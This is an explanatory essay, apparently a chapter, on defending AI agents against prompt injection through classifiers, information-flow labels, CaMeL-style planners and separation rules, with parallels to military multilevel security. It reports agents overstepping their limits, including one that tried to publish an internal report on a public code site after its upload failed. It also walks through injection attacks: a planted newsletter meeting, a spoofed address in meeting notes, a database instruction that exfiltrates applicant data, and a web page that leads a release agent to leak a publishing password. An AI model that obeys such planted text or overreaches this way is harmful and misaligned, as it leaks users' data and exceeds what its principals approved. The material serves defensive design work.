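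Users were more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of those plans. This suggests that they pay more attention to a question about what they want done than to a request to run a particular command. SIGMA's users were likewise more willing to review a text than to press a key. The rejections of Claude Code's plans don't show that users would have spotted an attack in one, since people can reject a plan simply because they want something else.

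### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether a tool call may run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

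In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

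A classifier can catch mistakes that have nothing to do with labels, such as deleting the wrong files, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran without the classifier. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, not the ones they tested.

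### Counting approvals

A system of labels can reduce the number of confirmation prompts without leaving the decision to a model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests overlooked this benefit. In those tests, a task counted as failed if a label check blocked it, and the baseline was an unprotected agent that could do anything, even though many real agents need approval for every consequential action.

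Kolluri and colleagues call their goal autonomy, meaning the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without asking. They measure it in two ways. For a run τ of an agent, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that the policy does not permit automatically. The approval load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes. The other measure is the share of n tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each:

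TCR@k = (number of tasks i that the agent completes with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking for approval. With no limit on approvals, the measure is the ordinary task completion rate.

Their agent, Prudentia, is based on FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner in variables. Prudentia adds three things:

- **Knowledge of the policy.** The planner sees the rules for each tool and the current label of its context, so it can avoid steps that would need approval.
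- **A reason for opening hidden text.** Before it reads a variable, the planner has to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
- **Endorsement by the user.** The planner can ask the user to mark a piece of untrusted text as trusted before reading it.

Endorsement saves the most effort when one text leads to many actions. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the user only has to answer once.

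The table shows the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs without attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (%) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 | About 17 |

Adding label checks to the basic agent reduced the number of approvals by a third without lowering the share of tasks it completed. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. The approval figures include only completed tasks, so Prudentia's lower completion rate may explain a small part of the difference in approvals.

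Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses imitations of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The user asks the agent to comment on or vote for a post, but the page contains text meant to divert it. Across four models, the attacks diverted the basic agent in 15–29% of cases on GitLab and 36–61% on Reddit. The basic agent also needed one to four approvals per task on average, because every click counted as consequential. The attacks never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model.

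WASP is an easy test for this design because the agent can comment or vote without reading any untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks require the agent to read such text before choosing its next step, and Prudentia still needs a person's help with those tasks.

That help may be unreliable. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would reject any harmful call they were asked to approve, but most of Anthropic's testers approved one. When an agent asks for approval, the guarantee against prompt injection therefore depends on the person as well as the labels. Asking less often should help, since the testers became less careful as requests increased. But even early in a session, they caught only about one dangerous command in six.

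Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious, because endorsing the email would cover an eleventh job that an attacker had added to it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work, but suggest showing users the data's source and trust level. They chose not to let users declassify data this way, because whether private data is safe to release often depends on who will receive it and why.

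### Adoption in 2026

By late 2026, developers could use labels in some widely available agent software, but usually had to turn them on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three examples. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its repositories can label the results it returns. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that checks those labels only for selected tools from that server. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes label checks that developers can add by changing the configuration.

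Developers can connect other tools through a gateway that Microsoft has released. For each tool, they must describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. If a tool is already marked as read-only or as able to destroy data, the gateway could derive a cautious rule from that marking. This would take less effort but is likely to block more calls.

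Labels can also make the remaining prompts more informative. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, includes a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent reads both, the label on its reply to Marco lists only Alex as a permitted reader. The prompt can therefore state that sending the reply would share its contents with Marco, which is easier for Alex to judge than a request to approve a call to an email tool.

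Anthropic's classifier has spread faster. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated watching for approval prompts but skipping permissions was too dangerous to allow. One engineer there now uses auto mode for all his own code, often running three or four sessions at once. He still reviews the agent's actions when they affect other teams.

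Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. More productive teams may have adopted it first, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference the classifier caused. Still, the figure helps explain why companies want to get rid of the prompts.

### Will agents with labels fail too?

Few people bought general-purpose multilevel computers, but type enforcement and integrity levels reached millions of machines through Android and Windows. The rules worked best when they protected a narrow set of operations and asked the user few questions. So even if agents with labels follow the same rules, the failures of earlier multilevel systems don't by themselves show that these agents will fail too.

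Some of the work that multilevel security required is also much smaller for agents. In the 1980s, buyers had to modify applications written on the assumption that they would keep their access to a file. An agent already calls its tools through a program that can check each call, so developers can usually add labels without changing the tool itself. They also don't need a government evaluation before selling the result. Companies can take some labels from access lists they already have, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a private repository.

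Unlike older software, a language model can also adapt to a rule. When a multilevel system blocked a word processor from saving a file, the program could only report an error. A planner given the policy can make its consequential calls first or query a quarantined model for the one fact it needs. Prudentia's results show that this reduces the number of approvals.

This flexibility is dangerous if the policy has gaps, because a planner that looks for permitted routes may find one that the policy's author forgot to block. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it. A label check would also have stopped it, but only if the report had the right label and the check covered every way of publishing it.

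A complete policy is hard to write for an agent, as it was for earlier multilevel systems. In a statement for Neumann, the network security researcher Steven Bellovin describes trying to protect sensitive data at AT&T with a multilevel system in about 1999. He gave up because data had to move between levels in so many places, each of which needed a guard. So many people would have had to write guards that he could not be confident the guards were correct. An agent's labelling functions and policies could multiply in the same way, since each new tool needs its own.

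Agents also do more varied work than most military systems did. SIGMA handled messages, and its designers could list the few situations in which information had to move down a level. A personal assistant may have to pay a bill, answer a stranger and rearrange a trip, all based on text from outside. The assistant's designers can't copy Microsoft's compromise in Windows, which was to drop the ban on reading less trusted data. Microsoft could do this because most programs can read an untrusted document without obeying it. An agent may obey what it reads, so a design that ignored the effect of such reading would leave it open to prompt injection.

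Competition could still keep labels out of common use. Customers who rejected multilevel computers could keep data apart by buying a separate computer for each level. Users who find a labelled agent too restrictive can switch to a classifier, which usually stops dangerous calls, or turn the checks off. Labels are more likely to last in agents with a fixed job, such as sorting bug reports, where developers can write a policy that rarely gets in the way. In a general assistant, labels would have to cause few enough interruptions that users leave them on.

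## Keeping each level in its own system

Most armed forces that gave up on multilevel computers now give each classification level its own computers and network, so that no program handles two levels at once. Some agent designs also rely on separation, so that no single model handles untrusted text, private data and powerful tools together.

### One network for each level

The US military uses the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) for information up to Secret, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) for Top Secret intelligence, and another network for unclassified work. SIPRNet users need a Secret clearance, and staff treat everything on the network as Secret until someone reviews it for release. The computers on each network don't have to keep levels apart, so the military can buy ordinary commercial machines and concentrate on guarding the network's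 edge.

An analyst who needs three networks may have three computers under one desk. A KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch connects one keyboard, monitor and mouse to one computer at a time. The switch could become a link between levels. For example, a malicious program might store a few bits in the keyboard's memory for the next computer to read, so secure switches let signals travel only from the keyboard to the computer.

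Weather reports, news and software updates still have to reach the higher networks. A data diode can carry them over an optical fibre with a transmitter at the lower end and only a receiver at the upper end. The receiving side can't return even an acknowledgement, so the sender can't tell whether a file arrived and may send it several times. The Pump avoided this problem by returning acknowledgements after random delays. A diode doesn't stop a malicious file from travelling up, as Cohen's virus did, but the file can't send anything back through it.

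### Browsing down

Browse-down access lets an analyst on a higher network view material on a lower one without changing computers. In one arrangement, the web browser runs on the lower network and sends only a picture of each page up to the analyst's screen.

The analyst's clicks and search terms still travel down. If someone planning a secret raid looks up a map of a particular village, the owner of the map site may learn something from the request. An agent that searches the web after reading the merger email has the same problem. The analyst could avoid it by copying a collection of maps up through a diode and searching the copy, but the copy goes out of date, and nobody can copy the entire web.

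Separate networks also make it hard to search across levels. Someone searching SIPRNet won't find a relevant report on JWICS or learn that it exists. People on the higher network can search both levels if someone has copied the lower material up, but whatever they write starts out at the higher level. A colleague on the lower network who needs one sentence of it has to wait for a reviewer to clear it.

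Separation also does not protect data from people on the same network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet, all of which she had clearance to read, and gave them to WikiLeaks.

### Limiting what one session can do

The simplest separation for agents is to leave out one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. Willison warns that the third is hard to remove, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link can send data out. He thinks people who combine tools from different developers can stay safe only by avoiding having all three parts together.

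Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in 2025, called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted input
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three must either be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval, or start a new session with an empty context, much as military sites purged a computer's memory between levels. Carrying over a summary or file from the old session would undo the separation.

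The office assistant has all three abilities. The table shows what happens if its designer removes one of them.

| Ability removed | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside mail | Add the colleague's meeting and tell the manager | It might mention the merger to the manager by mistake |
| Reading private mail | Read the newsletter and act on it | It misses the real meeting, and the newsletter can plant a false one |
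| Making changes and sending messages | Summarise all three emails for the worker | The worker has to do the rest, and the summary may be false |

Removing outside mail suits this task best. A designer can apply the rule by checking the list of tools, without tracking any labels. But the rule is crude because it permits an agent that both reads strangers' text and changes things, as in the second row, and such an agent can do damage even without private data.

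### Two models in place of one

In April 2023, Willison proposed separating the planner from a quarantined model, a design that FIDES later combined with labels. In his version, the planner never reads outside text and passes on the quarantined model's answers without seeing them.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design, which protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. For example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, so the planner has the quarantined model extract them. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document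 to the attacker.

### The office request as a CaMeL program

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, also checks the values. It has three parts:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python, a language that models write well, before anyone has fetched any data.
2. The quarantined model extracts values from text when the program asks it to. The program specifies the type of each value.
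3. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and joins the tags when it combines values.

The interpreter applies a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes a policy as a Python function that receives the call, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the office request, the planner might write this program:

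```
emails = get_newest_emails(3)
for email in emails:
    m = ask_quarantined("Find any meeting request", email, MeetingRequest)
    if m.found:
        add_event("Meeting", m.time)
        send_email(manager, "Meeting: " + m.time)
```

Suppose the email tool tags each message separately. For both calls, the company's policies accept only values that come from its own staff or the worker. They also let an email go only to people who may read everything in it. The program handles the three emails as follows.

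- **The lawyers' email.** The quarantined model finds no meeting request, so the program moves on.
- **The colleague's email.** The quarantined model returns Thursday at ten. The tags name the colleague as the source and all staff as permitted readers, so the program can add the event and tell the manager.
- **The newsletter.** The quarantined model may obey the planted instruction, but it can only fill in the fields of a meeting request. If it invents a meeting, the policy denies the calendar entry because the time came from an outsider.

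The newsletter can't make the agent forward the merger email because the program has no step that forwards anything. When one model read all three emails, the label checks had to block the useful calls along with the harmful ones. CaMeL can allow the useful calls because the merger email and the newsletter never affect the tags on Thursday's meeting.

Another benefit, Willison points out, is that the company that runs the planner sees only the user's request, and a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the private text. However, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planner's branches runs, and CaMeL has the side channels that Garby and colleagues identified.

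### What a fixed plan costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, reported that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks where the tasks depend on outsiders' text. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. It completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off, but only 4 to 6 with them on.

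The fixed plan makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

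Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write its whole program before it received any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result. In some cases, an agent requested data for one period and received data for a nearby one, and its program continued without detecting the mismatch. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions.

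Designers of such systems accept this loss. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A worker who asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox is asking for something close to an arbitrary task.

### Subagents that keep their tools

Zhou and colleagues loosen the separation by letting the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools. In their system, Elba, an agent writes a program in Haskell that can start subagents, which write their own programs.

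Haskell gives every program a type, which specifies what the program may do and what kind of result it returns. A program whose type is "whole number" can calculate but can't delete a file. Elba checks the type of each program before running it and rejects any that doesn't fit. The code around the agent, including the code that retries after an error, is also written in Haskell, so the same rules apply to it.

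Elba uses an existing Haskell library to track secrecy and integrity labels as the program runs. Suppose the office assistant starts a subagent to read the newsletter. The subagent becomes untrusted when it reads the text. It can still look up a web page the newsletter mentions, if the policy allows it, but it can't make a call that requires trusted data. Its answer comes back sealed and labelled, and the main agent can pass it to a tool without reading it, as in FIDES. CaMeL's quarantined model couldn't have looked up the page because it has no tools.

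The table shows how many of the 21 Slack tasks each system completed without attacks.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | Elba, policies off | Elba, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With policies on, Elba completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but still fewer than half of the 21 tasks. That is a small sample, though Elba had a similar advantage in a larger set of runs with attacks. Elba also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again after seeing data.

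AgentDojo's standard attacks failed against both systems even with the policies off, so they can't show whether the policies work. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete takeover. Whenever a subagent of Elba read a planted instruction, they replaced its real task with the attacker's text. With the policies off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is stronger evidence than most AgentDojo results because it doesn't depend on the attacker finding wording that works.

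### Asking who influenced an action

The systems described so far mostly sort text into trusted and untrusted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, keep a list of the people whose text has influenced the agent. An action may go ahead only if every person on the list has permission to take it. If X is the set of people and P(u, a) means that person u may take action a, the permitted actions are

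Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}.

The permissions come from the organisation's existing access lists. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report by Ben, the agent may do so if both of them have permission to update the record. In the office example, the agent could add a calendar entry based on the colleague's email if the colleague has permission to add events to the worker's calendar. Once the agent has read the newsletter, the same action fails because the newsletter's author doesn't have that permission.

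Adding a name to X can only remove permissions, as with the low-water mark. An agent can limit the loss by reading a document in a separate branch, so that its author's name never reaches the main context. If Ava asks for something only she may do and Ben asks for something only he may do, the agent can handle the requests in two branches. But a single action that needs information from both of them would still fail.

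Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested three ways of keeping the list on 351 simulated cases, without a language model.

| Who goes on the list | Legitimate tasks refused | Unsafe cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written something the agent read | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually wrote something the agent read | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

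The rule works well if the system knows who wrote what. But the test doesn't show how many tasks a real agent would complete, because in the AgentDojo runs the agent only read data and took no actions that the rule could have blocked.

They also prove that the rule prevents any action that someone on the list may not take, provided that the list is complete, which is hard to guarantee. For example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway can influence the agent without writing anything, by holding back one of two conflicting messages. The proof also doesn't cover messages, so a separate check would have to stop the agent from forwarding the merger email.

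### Secure parts that leak together

A system built from secure parts may not be secure. One example is an encryption device that works on single bits. It generates a random bit r and sends a copy through a confidential output, so that the intended receiver can decrypt the message. It then reads two confidential bits, x and y, and publishes

x ⊕ y ⊕ r,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. On its own, the device is perfectly secure. Because r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the published bit, whatever x and y are.

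Suppose someone connects the confidential output to the input for y. The flow rules allow this because both ends are confidential. But y then equals r, so the device publishes x ⊕ r ⊕ r, which is the secret x. The device is working as designed, but it was proved secure on the assumption that y is independent of r.

Military networks had a related weakness called the cascade problem. In an example from Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, one computer holds Top Secret and Secret data, and another holds Secret and Confidential data. A link between them carries only Secret data. An attacker with malicious software on both computers can leak a Top Secret file in three steps:

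1. The software on the first computer relabels the file as Secret.
2. The file crosses the link as ordinary Secret data.
3. The software on the second computer relabels it as Confidential.

The officials who approved each computer had accepted the risk of a leak between neighbouring levels, but nobody had approved a system that could leak Top Secret data to people with only a Confidential clearance.

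Millen gives each possible leak a risk score, and gives each computer a resistance equal to the largest risk it can handle. A leak from Top Secret to Secret scores 2, one from Secret to Confidential scores 1, and one from Top Secret to Confidential scores 3. The two computers in the example therefore need resistances of only 2 and 1. He cautiously assumes that a route is as hard to attack as its strongest computer, so this route has a resistance of 2. That is less than the risk of 3 for a leak from Top Secret to Confidential, so the network has a cascade problem.

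Millen discusses an argument that two moderately secure systems in a row can match one very secure system. This holds only if their flaws are independent. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of working on each system, it has a 0.01% chance of working on both. If both run the same operating system and share the flaw, the chance could be as high as 1%. Agents in the same company often run the same model, so wording that fools one agent may well fool the next.

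### When agents pass on instructions

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can fail even if each one uses CaMeL. In their setup, one agent read a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator gave both instructions. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

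The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original programs, but the orchestrator's program put the summary into a request for the messaging agent to send it. The messaging agent treated all of that text as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

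Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of it. The data keeps its tags. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks in each test.

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
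|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These attacks were too weak to show a difference between the defences with the newest models. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering, which the new message format prevents. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers agents in a hierarchy that call each other directly. Securing agents that communicate through shared files or a shared memory remains an open problem.

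### A web reader and a release agent

Suppose a software company has two agents that share a repository of code and notes. The research agent reads the web and writes notes in the repository, but has no access to secrets. The release agent never opens web pages, but it reads the repository and has the password it needs to publish new versions of the company's software.

Each agent seems to obey the Rule of Two. The research agent reads untrusted text and makes changes, but has no private data. The release agent has private data and can communicate with the outside, but reads only the company's own files. An attacker can still reach the password:

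1. The attacker puts up a web page about a programming error, with an instruction to include the publishing password in the next release.
2. The research agent copies the page into its notes. It doesn't have to obey the instruction, only quote it.
3. The release agent reads the notes as part of the project and follows the instruction.
4. The new version carries the password to everyone who downloads it.

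Together, the agents have the whole lethal trifecta. The mistake was to treat the repository as trusted because only the company's agents write to it. Khan's attack on Cline worked similarly. The agent that answered bug reports had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the release process, which had them.

To find such routes, someone has to check the whole network. They can draw a map with a point for every agent, data store and outside source, and an arrow wherever information can pass from one to another. The network is in danger if one route leads from a stranger to an agent that can use a secret, and another leads from that agent to the outside. A computer can easily find these routes. The number of steps in Millen's method for military networks grows with the cube of the number of points, so a map with a thousand points would take about a billion steps.

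Drawing the map is harder because it must include calendars, caches, saved memories and people who copy text from one agent to another. Millen notes that staff sometimes carried tapes between computers with no link between them, and that this created the same risk if it happened often. A strong component on a route isn't necessarily a barrier. In one of his examples, two highly secure encryption devices seem to protect a connection, but they pass the data from one weak computer to another. Similarly, an agent's gateway that checks passwords and forwards every message would not stop planted instructions.

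The check also needs an estimate of each agent's resistance. Military designers could use a computer's Orange Book class as a rough guide, but no comparable rating exists for a model's resistance to prompt injection. A cautious designer would assume that any model can fail and count only barriers built from ordinary code. In the example, the repository could store the source of every note, and the release agent's planner could receive notes from the web only as hidden data. The company could also require a person to approve each file that the release agent reads, though that person might stop reading carefully.

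Millen shows that a network may pass the check and then fail it after someone connects another computer, even if all the new connections go through the network's most secure machine. The company would therefore have to repeat the check whenever an agent gets a new tool or place to store files. If it finds a dangerous route, it can usually break the route by removing one connection. Choosing the cheapest set of changes for a large network is much harder. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.
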